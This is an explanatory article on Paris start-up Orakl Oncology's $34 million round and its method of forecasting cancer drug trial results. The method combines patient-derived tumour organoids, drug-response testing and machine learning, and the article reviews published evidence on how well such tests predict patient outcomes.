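# Orakl Oncology's $34 million round and the forecasting of cancer drug trials with lab-grown tumours and AI

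## The company, the $34 million round and what it sells

Orakl Oncology is a Paris biotechnology company that forecasts how cancer drugs will perform in clinical trials. Its scientists take tumour cells from patients, grow them into small three-dimensional cultures called organoids, and test drugs on them. They combine the results with the patients' medical records in a machine-learning model. The customers are drugmakers, who want to know whether a drug is likely to work before they pay for a large trial.

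On 12 November 2026 the company announced a $34 million Series A, typically a start-up's first big venture capital round after seed funding. Norrsken VC of Sweden and the French firm Singular co-led the round, as Stanciuc reported in *Orakl Oncology raises $34M to predict cancer drug results with AI* (2026). *Orakl Oncology Raises $34M to Scale Virtual Cancer Patient Cohorts* (Pennic, 2026) lists the new investors as InfraVia, Serena, teampact.ventures, Plug and Play and the Patient Autonome Fund, which the French public investment bank Bpifrance manages. Three earlier backers, Verve Ventures, Speedinvest and HCVC, put in more money, as did a few individuals, including Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face.

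Orakl puts its total funding at $50 million. It raised €3 million in October 2023 and €11 million in December 2024. Chaturvedi (2026), in *Orakl Oncology Raises $34 Million in Series A*, gives the new round as €30 million, which implies about $1.13 to the euro. At that rate, the earlier €14 million comes to roughly $16 million, which brings the total to almost exactly $50 million. Some of the total may be grant money. In *McDermott advises Orakl Oncology on a EUR 11 Million Seed Funding Round*, the law firm McDermott Will & Emery mentions support from Bpifrance that included the Grand Prix i-Lab, a French state prize for start-ups.

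The company came out of Gustave Roussy, a large cancer centre in Villejuif, south of Paris. Gustave Roussy (2023) announced the spin-out on 14 March 2023. The centre's technology-transfer arm co-founded the company with three scientists. Fanny Jaulin, now chief executive, led the Gustave Roussy laboratory where the work began. Diane-Laure Pagès, an engineer and cancer biologist, is chief operating officer. Gustave Ronteix, an engineer with a background in quantitative biology and immuno-oncology, is chief technology officer.

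The tie to the hospital has commercial value because the company needs a steady supply of patients' tumours to grow. Speedinvest led the €3 million round, and its partner Andrea Zitna praised the quality of the company's tissue bank and "the scope of their exclusive relationship with Gustave Roussy" in the press release (Orakl Oncology, 2023). That first round was to pay for a laboratory and staff, including organoid scientists and an AI researcher. The company chose to start with colorectal and pancreatic cancer. Singular then led the €11 million seed round, which was to pay for the launch of two products, O-Predict and O-Validate, according to the company's release in 1stOncology's *Orakl Oncology Raises €11 million* (2024).

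### What a cancer trial measures

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people before a regulator decides whether to approve it. Phase 1 tests safety, phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a given disease, and phase 3 tests it in larger populations and against the alternatives (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018, *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*). *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) notes that companies increasingly enrol patients instead of healthy volunteers in phase 1, to look for early signs that the drug works and drop weak candidates before the expensive trials begin.

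An arm is a group of patients in a trial who receive the same treatment. In a typical phase 3 trial, one arm gets the standard chemotherapy and another gets the chemotherapy plus the new drug, with patients assigned at random. Many early trials have a single arm, so researchers can compare its results only with past experience.

O-Predict forecasts response rate and progression-free survival (PFS), two results that cancer drug trials report. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. PFS is the time from the start of treatment, or from assignment to it, until the cancer worsens or the patient dies. Trials usually report the median. A median PFS of six months means that half of the patients in that arm of the trial had got worse or died by then.

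A drug can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other. A tumour that shrinks quickly and then grows back counts as a response, but the patient's PFS may still be short. A drug that only holds tumours steady can lengthen PFS while producing hardly any responses. Solid tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so a high response rate is informative even in a single arm. PFS is harder to interpret without a comparison because it depends heavily on how fast the patients' disease was already progressing, and a median of six months could be excellent in one group and poor in another. A drugmaker deciding whether to continue with a drug therefore needs to know the difference between arms at least as much as the result for any one of them.

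### How many cancer drugs fail

Most cancer drugs that enter trials never win approval. Orakl put the failure rate at 96% in its 2023 press release and said in its 2024 release that only 4% of candidates reach patients. The 2023 release cites a chart on the data portal Statista, *Clinical trial success rates by therapeutic area 2020*, but the chart's summary gives a cancer drug a 2.4% chance of getting from phase 1 to approval, a failure rate of nearly 98%. It also gives a drug that has reached phase 3 a 35.5% chance. Wong and colleagues had published the same 35.5% two years before the study that Statista cites, and their overall success rate for cancer was 3.4%, a failure rate of 96.6%. Orakl's figure therefore very probably comes from their work, directly or indirectly.

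In 406,038 entries of trial data from January 2000 to October 2015, 57.6% of cancer programmes moved from phase 1 to phase 2, 32.7% from phase 2 to phase 3, and 35.5% from phase 3 to approval. A programme here means one drug tested against one disease.

Multiplying those three rates gives nearly 7%, about double the 3.4%. The gap comes from programmes that were still running when the data ended. For the overall rate, Wong and colleagues take these out of the denominator:

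overall rate = approvals ÷ (all programmes that entered phase 1 − programmes still running in any phase)

A programme still running in phase 2 or 3 has already passed phase 1. The formula leaves out these programmes but counts every early failure, so the overall figure is too low. It is hard to say by how much, because nobody knew in 2015 which of the running programmes would succeed.

Whether one counts programmes or drugs matters even more. Companies often try the same drug against several cancers. If it wins approval for one and fails in four others, a count by programme records four failures out of five, although the drug reached patients. When Wong and colleagues looked only at each drug's lead indication (roughly, the disease its developer put first), the success rate for cancer rose to 11.4%. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* found a similar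 rate. Of 261 drugs that had their first trial in people in the United States between 2007 and 2017, 27 (10.3%) had won approval. Most of the others were still in development or had an unknown status, so the share may yet rise.

More recently, Chancellor, of the data company Citeline, analysed programmes from 2014 to 2023 and found that a cancer drug entering phase 1 had a 4.7% chance of approval, against 6.7% across all diseases. That is a failure rate of 95.3%, so Orakl's 96% is reasonably close if it refers to drug-and-disease pairs. *Estimating clinical trial success rates and related parameters in oncology*, which covers 24,448 cancer programmes between 2005 and 2018, reports a 3.3% chance of approval. Single-year figures vary much more. Wong and colleagues put the cancer rate at 1.7% in 2012 and 8.3% in 2015, and a composite rate reported by Business Wire rose from 4% in 2022 to 10%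 in 2023.

How much a forecast could save depends on why the drugs fail. In *Orakl Oncology*, its Business France profile for a 2024 trade fair, the company blamed a development process that misses the complexity of cancer, and said that the drugs lack efficacy in patients. That is surely a large part of it, but *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer* also lists safety problems, lack of money and trials that cannot recruit enough patients. Chancellor adds that so many companies pursue similar cancer drugs that only the most distinctive have good market prospects, and that poor market potential is a leading cause of abandonment across the industry. Wong and colleagues count a programme as terminated for any of these reasons, even if the trial meets its goals and the sponsor decides to stop anyway.

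A perfect forecast of how tumours respond would help with drugs that don't work well enough. It would help much less with drugs that are toxic or that work about as well as three others already on sale, so it would not cut the 96% failure rate to zero.

There is still a lot of room for improvement in efficacy. Phase 2, where companies usually learn whether a drug works, is the hardest phase to pass in Chancellor's data, with only 28% of programmes across all diseases succeeding. AI has so far made little visible difference there. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that, in the most recent three-year window, AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies succeeded 75% of the time in phase 1, well above their peers. In phase 2 they did about as well as everyone else. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*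 describes the same pattern for AI-discovered molecules, with success rates approaching 90% in phase 1 and around 40%, the historical average, in phase 2.

The largest share of the programmes Roland describes used AI to design a molecule, usually against a target biologists already knew. Better design can make a drug safer and improve how the body absorbs and processes it, which is most of what phase 1 checks. Orakl is trying to forecast whether blocking the target helps patients, which is a separate question.

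### What Orakl sells, and to whom

With O-Predict, Orakl forecasts how patients would respond to a customer's drug candidate. The company tests the drug on a virtual cohort, a set of organoids with matched patient data, chosen to resemble the trial's patients. It then predicts the trial's response rate and progression-free survival (PFS).

O-Validate works the other way around. Customers can start with their own prediction, such as a drug target picked out by their software, and use Orakl's tumours to test it in living tissue. The product is for ordinary drug developers as well as biotech companies built on AI and data, which may have plenty of hypotheses but no laboratory.

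Orakl also looks for biomarkers, measurable features of a tumour or patient that indicate who is likely to benefit. These may be worth paying for. Wong and colleagues found that programmes which used biomarkers to select patients had a 10.3% chance of approval, against 5.5% for those that didn't. The comparison covers all diseases, not just cancer. The programmes also weren't randomly assigned to use biomarkers, so part of the difference may be because the drugs in programmes that used them were better understood.

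Orakl wants to do more than sell a service. EQT Foundation's *Accelerating precision oncology with advanced tumor avatars* describes a platform that also informs in-licensing, the purchase of rights to another company's drug, and that should eventually supply Orakl with drugs of its own. A July 2026 agreement that lets Orakl test four of Sanofi's cancer drugs is a step in that direction. Using forecasts to pick its own drugs would expose Orakl more to its mistakes, because it would bear losses that fall mostly on the customer when it sells a forecast.

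Published accounts describe demand from large drugmakers differently. Stanciuc cites Norrsken as saying that 18 of the world's 20 biggest drugmakers are in talks with Orakl. Norrsken also credits the system with 90% accuracy. Pennic describes a "commercial pipeline" that spans 18 of the top 20, and adds that Orakl is converting first engagements into multi-year collaborations.

"In talks" means that people have met, and the drugmakers may not have paid anything. A "commercial pipeline" is a sales term for all the deals a company might close, from a first call to a contract awaiting signature. It could describe the same 18 conversations, or it could include some paid pilot projects. The phrase could be misread to mean that Orakl's forecasts already guide the drug pipelines of 18 companies. Neither account gives revenue or the number of signed contracts. Meeting nearly every large drugmaker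 a little over a year after the commercial launch is a real achievement for a small company, but large drugmakers meet many suppliers, and a meeting is weak evidence that they have checked the forecasts and found them good.

Orakl's round is mid-sized among the year's financings in AI for drug trials. Altis Labs of Toronto raised $25 million in September for software that aims to detect a treatment's effect earlier in a cancer trial (Breymeyer, *Altis Labs raises $25M for AI cancer trial endpoint*, 2026). In October the Swiss start-up Atlas Bio launched with $12.5 million to predict drug responses by simulation, including responses in phase 2 trials (Eeckhout, *Atlas Bio launches with $12.5M to eliminate animal testing*, 2026). Pathos AI raised far more, with a Series E of $237 million (Pharmaceutical Business Review, *Pathos AI completes $237m Series E round to expand oncology pipeline*).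 Pathos has its own cancer drugs to develop, and trials cost far more than forecasts, so the difference in funding is little evidence of whose predictions are better.

Most of Orakl's plans for its $34 million involve producing more data. It intends to produce five times as much in the laboratory and to add lung and gastric cancer to the colorectal and pancreatic tumours it began with. It will also set up teams in the United States and the United Kingdom, and it wants to apply its forecasts to more than ten drug programmes, according to Chaturvedi. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades*, citing Citeline, reports 9,036 cancer programmes in development worldwide in 2026. Orakl's forecasts would cover a small fraction of these, but ten forecasts with known outcomes would be a useful record for a young company.

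Orakl will also need fresh tumour tissue for each new cancer, along with the medical records of the patients it came from, because a model trained on bowel and pancreatic tumours may not accurately predict how a lung tumour will behave. Pennic reports that the company is negotiating with more than 15 additional cancer centres in Europe, North America and Asia.

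## Growing tumours in the lab and testing drugs on them

An organoid begins as a piece of living tumour, which a surgeon cuts out or a radiologist draws out through a needle. Surgery yields far more material. But many patients with advanced cancer never have an operation, so a company that wants organoids from the kind of patient who joins a drug trial must be able to grow them from needle biopsies.

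Fanny Jaulin's laboratory at Gustave Roussy, where Orakl's work began, published its procedure in *Implementing patient derived organoids in functional precision medicine* (Cartry, Bedja and colleagues, 2023). The researchers grew organoids from 25 patients with colorectal cancer and tested 25 approved drugs on the organoids. Orakl may have changed the details since, but most laboratories follow the same main steps.

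### From biopsy to organoid

The team began work on each sample within an hour of collecting it. They minced the tissue and shook it for an hour with enzymes that digest the material between cells, which released about 10,000 live cells per milligram of tumour. They then filtered out the lumps, removed the red blood cells and mixed the rest into Matrigel, a gel extracted from a mouse tumour. The gel supports the cells on all sides, so they don't spread out into a flat layer.

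The laboratory covers the gel with a liquid growth medium, which it replaces three times a week. The medium contains nutrients, along with proteins and chemicals that imitate the signals stem cells receive in the body. Some of these signals keep the cells dividing, while others stop them from maturing. *Necessary, Legendary and Detrimental Components of Human Colorectal Organoid Culture Medium* (Benelli, 2026) traces most of today's recipes to one that Sato and Clevers published in 2011 for human colon cells.

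Every 7 to 14 days the team broke the organoids apart and replanted the pieces in fresh gel, a step called a passage. Growing enough cells for a large test takes several passages. The panel tests 25 drugs at three concentrations, with three wells per concentration, so it fills 225 wells. At 750 cells per well, that requires nearly 170,000 cells, before controls or losses. Cartry and colleagues grew 300,000 to 400,000 cells for each patient.

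Healthy cells from the same organ can also thrive in the medium, so the cells that grow may not be cancer. In *Human cancer models*, Habowski, Kouassi and colleagues (2026) tried to grow organoids from 186 biopsies taken in PASS-01, a trial in advanced pancreatic cancer. In roughly 25–40% of the samples, nearly normal cells grew. The team distinguished them from cancer cells by looking for mutations in KRAS, a gene mutated in most pancreatic cancers. Without such a check, a laboratory could test a drug on healthy tissue and record the result as the tumour's.

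Cartry and colleagues compared their organoids with the original tumours under the microscope, stained them for two proteins typical of bowel cells and sequenced their DNA. Of the 35 mutations they could compare, 33 matched (94%). One organoid lacked a mutation that its tumour had, and another had one that its tumour seemed to lack. The results are good, but the comparison covered only 18 cancer genes, and cells with the same mutations can still respond differently to a drug. Acar (2026) warns in *Patient-derived tumor organoids* that long culture can gradually change which genes the cells use, so laboratories need to repeat the checks.

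Organoids that pass can be frozen, usually in a solution with 10% DMSO, a solvent that protects cells from ice. All 25 of the Gustave Roussy organoids grew again after thawing. *Pancreatic Cancer Organoids in the Field of Precision Medicine* reports a much lower recovery rate for pancreatic tumours at a Helsinki laboratory, with an early estimate of 20–50%. A company may therefore be able to use considerably fewer samples than it has frozen.

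### Exposing organoids to a drug

To test the drugs, the Gustave Roussy team separated the organoids into single cells, and a robot placed them in small drops of gel on a plate. Two days later, when new organoids had begun to form, the robot added the drugs. Control wells received only the solvent. On day 8 the team measured how much living material was left in each well and divided it by the amount in the controls to get a percentage called the viability.

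Labs usually measure viability in bulk. A reagent breaks the cells open and glows in proportion to their ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. This is quick and cheap, and in Cartry and colleagues' tests the glow had a correlation above 0.86 with the size of the organoids. But it gives one number for the whole well. A viability of 50% could mean that every organoid has shrunk by half, or that half have died and the others are unharmed. The second case is more worrying for a patient, since the survivors could regrow the tumour. Any connective-tissue cells left in the culture also add to the glow.

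The alternative is to photograph the organoids and have software outline and measure each one. A laboratory can do this repeatedly during a test because it doesn't have to destroy the cells. It can also add fluorescent labels. *3D imaging analysis on an organoid-based platform* describes a test on pancreatic organoids with separate labels for dying cells, tumour cells and connective-tissue cells. Imaging takes more equipment and analysis, and may not be worth the effort for ordinary chemotherapy. Smabers, Wensink and colleagues (2024), in *Organoids as a biomarker for personalized treatment in metastatic colorectal cancer*, compared the ATP method with a fluorescent dye read with an imaging system. The methods gave comparable results, and the choice between them made no difference to how well the organoids matched the patients.

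The laboratory also has to test the right form of the drug. The body converts irinotecan, a common bowel cancer drug, into a more active substance called SN-38, and both teams tested SN-38. A new drug that the liver has to activate could look useless in a dish if the laboratory doesn't account for this.

### Reading a dose-response curve

Testing several concentrations gives a dose-response curve, which plots viability against dose. Suppose a laboratory tests a drug on organoids from two patients, A and B, and gets these results:

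| Concentration (micromolar) | Viability, patient A | Viability, patient B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 10 | 20% | 35% |
| 100 | 5% | 35% |

The IC50 is the concentration that cuts viability to 50%. For patient A, viability falls from 60% at 1 micromolar to 20% at 10 micromolar, and 50% is a quarter of the way down. Each step in the table is a factor of ten, so a quarter of a step is a factor of 10^0.25, and the IC50 is about 1.8 micromolar. For patient B, viability falls from 55% to 35% over the same step, and 50% is again a quarter of the way down, so the IC50 is also about 1.8 micromolar.

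The area under the curve (AUC) takes in the whole range. The simplest method is to average each pair of neighbouring viabilities, add up the averages and divide by the largest possible total, which is 400 for four steps:

A: (95 + 75 + 40 + 12.5) ÷ 400 = 0.56

B: (97.5 + 75 + 45 + 35) ÷ 400 = 0.63

A lower area means a more sensitive tumour, so A is more sensitive than B. The IC50 doesn't show this difference because it doesn't account for high doses, where about a third of B's cells survive no matter how much drug the laboratory adds. In practice, laboratories usually test more concentrations and fit a smooth curve. Smabers and colleagues tested ten and found that the AUC was the most robust measure they tried.

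Viability has another weakness, which is that it depends on how fast the organoids grow. Imagine a drug that stops growth completely without killing anything. If the untreated organoids grow eightfold during the test, the treated ones end up at 12.5% of the control. If the untreated organoids only double, the treated ones end up at 50%. The drug has done the same thing to both, but the fast-growing tumour looks far more sensitive. Smabers and colleagues therefore also measured the organoids at the start and used a growth-rate score:

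GR = 2^(log₂(treated ÷ start) ÷ log₂(control ÷ start)) − 1

The adjusted score is 1 if the drug does nothing, 0 if it stops growth and negative if it kills cells. Both tumours in the example score 0. The adjustment improved the match with patients' responses.

### How often it works and how long it takes

In Ulm, Germany, Gout, Perkhofer and colleagues built a pancreatic cancer biobank from 169 patients. They report in *Pancreatic cancer patient-derived organoids capture therapy response and tumor evolution* (2025) that drug testing succeeded 61.5% of the time and took 32 days. In PASS-01, Habowski and colleagues grew cancerous organoids from about 48% of patients' biopsies and had drug data a median of 70 days after receiving the tissue.

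The difference in success may be smaller than it looks. The Ulm biobank contains 83 tested organoids, which is 49% of the number of patients, so the 61.5% presumably leaves out some of the patients recruited. The difference in speed is harder to discount, although the PASS-01 team had samples shipped from six institutions in the United States and Canada and tested more than 120 compounds. Cartry and colleagues took a median of six weeks with colorectal cancer. They succeeded with 8 of 13 needle biopsies (also 61.5%) and 63% of surgical samples.

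Success rates depend heavily on how a laboratory defines success. In Helsinki nearly every pancreatic sample started to grow, but only about half could be grown beyond the third passage. *Culture media composition influences patient-derived organoid ability to predict therapeutic responses* (Hogenson, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports a 52% success rate in a study that enrolled 163 patients with cancers of the digestive system. Only 36 of the organoids grew for more than three passages, and the team used 18 in the study, or about one for every nine patients. Most of the other 18 grew slowly or had connective-tissue cells in the culture. When organoids failed to form at all, the main cause was too few tumour cells in the sample. This is hard to avoid with needle biopsies. In those of Cartry and colleagues, tumour-cell content ranged from zero to 70%.

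The success rate also depends on the type of cancer. *Patient-Derived Cancer Organoids as Predictors of Treatment Response*, a 2021 review, lists rates from 31% for a cancer of the oesophagus to 90% for colorectal cancer. Orakl's experience with bowel and pancreatic tumours is therefore a weak guide to how many lung and gastric tumours it will manage to grow. Even so, growing organoids is easier than the older method of growing a patient's tumour in mice. In *Patient-derived organoids guide personalized therapy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues report success with 69% of organoids and 31% of mouse transplants from 66 pancreatic cancer samples.

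Smaller tests save time because the laboratory has to grow fewer cells first. In *Preserving predictive power with minimal PDOs*, Abouleila, Verkerk and colleagues (2026) used a Yamaha cell-handling machine to cut the number of organoids per well from 250 to 10, so the same harvest fills 25 times as many wells. Results from the small test correlated with those from the standard one at 0.67 to 0.85. This is encouraging, but at 0.67 one test accounts for less than half of the variation in the other, so a company could not simply mix old and new results in one dataset. Some of the team work for Yamaha, which has an interest in the outcome.

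Other groups put the cells into tiny gel droplets. *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for "ex vivo clinical trials"* (Howe, 2026) gives a turnaround of 14 days for this format, compared with six weeks for standard organoids. In *Re-evaluating breast malignant pleural effusion* (2026), the developers of one such device report a turnaround of about seven days.

Speed matters most to a doctor who has a patient waiting. Orakl can test a customer's drug on organoids it froze years ago, so the share of tumours that grow probably matters more to it than speed. A quicker test would still help, because the cells would go through fewer passages and have less time to change.

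### Choices that change the answer

Two competent laboratories can get different results from testing the same drug on the same tumour, partly because they use different growth media. Hogenson and colleagues grew five pancreatic organoids in two common media, one of which contained the growth signal Wnt. Most were more sensitive to fluorouracil and oxaliplatin in the medium without Wnt, and more sensitive to gemcitabine in the medium with it. All three are standard drugs for pancreatic cancer, so the medium alone could change which treatment looks best.

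One of the five came from a patient whose cancer had progressed on a combination that included oxaliplatin. In the Wnt medium, the team wrongly classed the organoid as sensitive to oxaliplatin. In the other medium, they classed it as intermediate, which they counted as a match with the patient's response. The review *Developments in gastrointestinal organoid cultures to recapitulate tissue environments* (2025) cites similar work by Huang and colleagues, in which pancreatic organoids in a Wnt-free medium responded to drugs much like the mouse-grown tumours they came from.

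A single ingredient in the growth medium can distort a drug test. Many media contain N-acetylcysteine, an antioxidant that protects cells from stress but also interferes with platinum drugs such as oxaliplatin. Smabers and colleagues found that it raised the median AUC for oxaliplatin-based treatment by 24%, making tumours look more resistant than they were. Leaving it out did not slow the organoids' growth, and the correlation between test results and patients' responses rose from 0.3 to 0.77 in the small set they used for the comparison.

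Benelli lists other possible causes. A common base medium contains vanadate, which amplifies many of the growth signals inside cells and could make the cells resistant to drugs that block those signals. Many laboratories also use fluid from other cell cultures as a cheap source of growth factors. This fluid can make up as much as 80% of the medium, and its exact contents are unknown. *Harnessing human tumor organoids for cancer modeling and precision therapy* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gel Matrigel varies from batch to batch, and that pancreatic organoids resist several chemotherapies more strongly in a stiffer gel.

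The range of concentrations can matter as much as the medium. Suppose the drug in the table never gets above 1 micromolar in patients' blood. Up to that concentration, the areas for A and B are nearly equal, at 0.85 and 0.86, so the difference between them came from concentrations that no patient's blood would reach. Cartry and colleagues avoided this problem by testing drugs at or below the levels measured in patients. That is straightforward for approved drugs, but for a drug that has barely entered trials, the laboratory may have to estimate those levels from animal data.

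Finally, researchers have to decide which organoids count as sensitive. Cartry and colleagues scored each result by dividing the average AUC of all their organoids by the AUC of the organoid being scored, then adding the share of the graph above that organoid's curve. They called a score over 1.9 a "hit". Whether a tumour qualified could therefore depend on which other tumours were in the collection. Patient A would score 1.70 if the average AUC were 0.70, and 1.97 if it were 0.85.

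They chose 1.9 as the cutoff because a quarter of all their scores lay above it, so the average patient had 6.16 hits among 25 drugs, or about 25%. This is a sensible way to pick out the most promising drug for one patient, but it cannot forecast a response rate, because the cutoff fixes the overall share of hits in advance.

*Unified framework for patient-derived, tumor-organoid-based predictive testing* (Tan, Mouradov and colleagues, 2023) bases its cutoffs on response rates from clinical trials. Smabers and colleagues similarly labelled the most resistant third of organoids as resistant because about 60% of patients respond to the treatment. Both methods need a known response rate. For a new drug, that rate is what Orakl's customer wants to find out, so the cutoff has to come from another source, such as older drugs that work in a similar way.

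### Which tumours grow

The biopsies that grow into organoids may not represent all patients. Habowski and colleagues found that organoids grew more often from patients whose cancer progressed faster. If half of a trial's patients had fast-moving disease, and organoids grew from 60% of them but only 36% of the others, the overall success rate would be 48%, as in PASS-01, and 62.5% of the organoids would come from the fast group. A forecast that treated these organoids as representative of the trial's patients could easily predict too short a PFS.

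The direction of the error isn't always so clear. In the same study, organoids grew more often from "classical" pancreatic tumours, and patients with that type tend to do better than those with the "basal" type. Organoids also grew more often from tumours with KRAS mutations. That could partly be a side effect of the quality check, because a cancer without a KRAS mutation is harder to tell from normal tissue when the check looks for that mutation.

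Cartry and colleagues found fewer hits in organoids from patients who had been through more rounds of treatment, so a collection from heavily treated patients would make a drug look weaker than it would be in a trial of newly diagnosed patients. A company can correct for some of this by choosing organoids that match a trial's patients or by giving rarer kinds of tumour more weight, but it can't correct for tumours that never grow in its medium.

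### Immune cells, blood vessels and connective tissue

A standard organoid contains only cancer cells, while a tumour in the body also contains immune cells, blood vessels and connective tissue. Many immunotherapies work by freeing T cells to attack the tumour. Such a drug would do nothing in a dish without T cells, so the tumour would look resistant.

Drugs that act on blood vessels have the same problem. Of the 23 patients whose organoids Smabers and colleagues tested, 19 received bevacizumab, which works mainly on a tumour's blood supply, so the team could test only the rest of their treatment. If a trial compared chemotherapy with chemotherapy plus a drug like bevacizumab, tests on standard organoids would predict no difference between the arms, even if the drug worked well. The lack of vessels also affects tests of other drugs. In a dish, a drug reaches the organoids directly from the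 surrounding liquid, whereas in a patient it may never reach the parts of a tumour with a poor blood supply.

Researchers are trying to replace the missing cells by growing them with the organoids in co-cultures. Caruso, Delvecchio and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-derived organoids in functional precision oncology*, describe three kinds of experiment with immune cells. One group grew organoids with T cells from the same patient, and could pick out and multiply the T cells that recognised the tumour. Another studied drugs that free T cells to attack the tumour, using a culture exposed to air on one side, which preserves the tumour's own immune and connective-tissue cells. Others have shown that CAR-T cells, T cells engineered to attack cancer, can kill tumour organoids. Caruso and colleagues consider these methods still largely experimental.

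Zhou and colleagues describe a chip for drug testing on which organoids grow with their own small blood vessels. Co-cultures with fibroblasts, the main cells of connective tissue, have shown that these cells can change how a tumour grows and responds to drugs, according to Acar. Tests without fibroblasts may therefore be somewhat inaccurate, even for a drug aimed directly at the cancer cells.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Application and challenges of tumor organoid technology in precision immunotherapy* that immune cells are difficult to keep alive and active in the gel for long. The standard medium makes this harder because, as Benelli notes, it contains corticosterone, a hormone that suppresses the immune system, and nicotinamide, which has strongly inhibited immune cells in some experiments. A co-culture of immune and cancer cells therefore needs a different medium, which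 may change how the cancer cells respond.

The droplet method avoids part of the problem by testing fresh tissue within days, while its immune cells are still alive. But that loses much of the advantage of a frozen collection, which a company can retest whenever a customer brings a new drug. To test immunotherapies on organoids from its freezer, Orakl would have to add immune cells each time, ideally from the same patient, which would require storing the patient's blood as well as the tumour.

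## Checking the lab test against what happened to patients

A drug test on organoids is only useful for forecasting a trial if organoids and patients tend to respond alike. To check this, researchers expose a patient's organoids to the drugs the patient receives. They use a cutoff to classify the organoids as sensitive or resistant, and scans to determine whether the patient responded. Then they count how often the two results agree across patients. Orakl has made its own comparison, but most of the evidence comes from other groups.

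Doctors usually read the scans by a set of rules called RECIST. A response means the measured tumours have shrunk by at least 30% in total diameter, and progression means they have grown by at least 20%. Patients in between have stable disease. Researchers differ on whether to count stable disease as a success or a failure, so the same organoid result can be a correct prediction in one study and an incorrect one in another.

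### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

An early example comes from Vlachogiannis, Hedayat and colleagues (2018), in *Patient-derived organoids model treatment response of metastatic gastrointestinal cancers*. They grew organoids from biopsies of patients with advanced cancers of the digestive system who had joined early-phase trials, and made 21 comparisons between organoids and patients. They reported a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 93%, a positive predictive value of 88% and a negative predictive value of 100%. Only one set of counts adds up to 21 and gives these rates:

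| | Patient responded | Patient did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Organoid sensitive | 7 | 1 |
| Organoid resistant | 0 | 13 |

Sensitivity is the share of true responders that the test finds, and specificity is the share of true non-responders that it rules out:

sensitivity = 7 ÷ (7 + 0) = 100%

specificity = 13 ÷ (13 + 1) = 93%

The predictive values start from the test result instead. They give the share of positive predictions, and of negative ones, that turn out right:

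positive predictive value = 7 ÷ (7 + 1) = 88%

negative predictive value = 13 ÷ (13 + 0) = 100%

These are excellent results, but there were only seven responses to detect. *Patient‐derived tumor organoids exhibit high predictive accuracy and clinical promise across cancers* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 100% for the sensitivity and 66% to nearly 100% for the specificity. *Patient-derived organoids as a predictive biomarker for treatment response in cancer patients* (Wensink, Elias and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 21 comparisons came from just 15 patients. It lists the definition of a response as "not specified" for both the organoids and the patients.

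The team ran some of the comparisons in mice. Regorafenib, a drug that works largely by attacking a tumour's blood supply, had no effect on the organoids in a dish, so the team implanted organoids in the livers of mice, where they could acquire blood vessels. The drug reduced the vessels in tumours from a patient who had done well on it, but not in tumours from a patient who hadn't.

A few individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. In one patient taking TAS-102, a chemotherapy pill, one liver tumour held steady while another grew rapidly. Slowing organoids from the growing tumour took about eight times as much of the drug as slowing those from the stable one by the same amount. Another patient's tumour had genetic features that suggested it would respond to cetuximab, an antibody that blocks a growth signal, but both the organoids and the patient were resistant to it.

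### Why the response rate matters

Predictive values depend on how many patients respond, even if the test itself stays the same. Li and colleagues pooled 31 studies of various cancers and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 79%. A test with those properties would give these results for drugs with different response rates:

| Patients who respond | Organoids that test sensitive | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
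|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 33% | 99% |
| 30% | 42% | 65% | 95% |
| 50% | 56% | 81% | 90% |

If 100 of 1,000 patients respond, the test finds 91 of them. But it also wrongly labels 189 of the 900 non-responders (21%) as sensitive, so only 91 of the 280 positive results are right.

For a trial forecast, the second column is the most important. A company that simply counted sensitive organoids would predict a response rate of 28% for a drug that helps 10% of patients. It can correct for this if it knows how accurate the test is for that drug:

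response rate = (share testing sensitive + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the pooled figures, this is (0.28 + 0.79 − 1) ÷ (0.91 + 0.79 − 1), or 10%. The result depends heavily on the specificity, for which Li and colleagues' confidence interval runs from 65% to 88%. With the same 28% of organoids sensitive, a specificity of 88% would give a response rate of 20%, and one of 72% would give a rate of zero. Nobody knows the specificity for a new drug in advance, so a company would have to use a figure from older drugs.

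### Later studies in colorectal cancer

Tan and colleagues set the cutoffs described earlier using untreated patients' organoids and response rates from published trials. They then applied the cutoffs to 29 treatments in 18 other patients, counting a treatment as a success if the tumours shrank or stayed stable for more than 24 weeks. Of the 11 treatments the test predicted would work, 10 did, and of the 18 it predicted would fail, 14 did. The test was right 24 times out of 29 (83%), while always predicting failure would have been right 15 times (52%), so the organoids clearly added information.

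The same team then ran a prospective study, FORECAST-1, in patients who had already been through at least two lines of treatment. It enrolled 30 patients, but the team could compare the test's predictions with patients' outcomes for only 10 treatments, given to nine patients. The test was right in nine of the 10 cases (90%). However, it predicted resistance every time, so it missed the only patient who benefited. Anyone who knew how rarely late treatments work could have matched its accuracy by always guessing resistance. In eight of the 10 cases, the results arrived after the treatment had started.

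Across both groups, patients whose organoids tested resistant got worse or died at about four times the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 3.97). This is relevant to Orakl's forecasts of progression-free survival (PFS), which measures the time until either event. But with only 39 treatments, the confidence interval runs from 1.36 to 11.57, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

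Tan and colleagues also found that the test was more accurate when the laboratory combined drugs that patients take together. For two common chemotherapy combinations, the result matched what happened to the patient in 16 of 19 cases with the drugs combined, and in 12 of 19 with the drugs tested separately. A company that forecasts a trial of chemotherapy plus a new drug should therefore test the whole combination.

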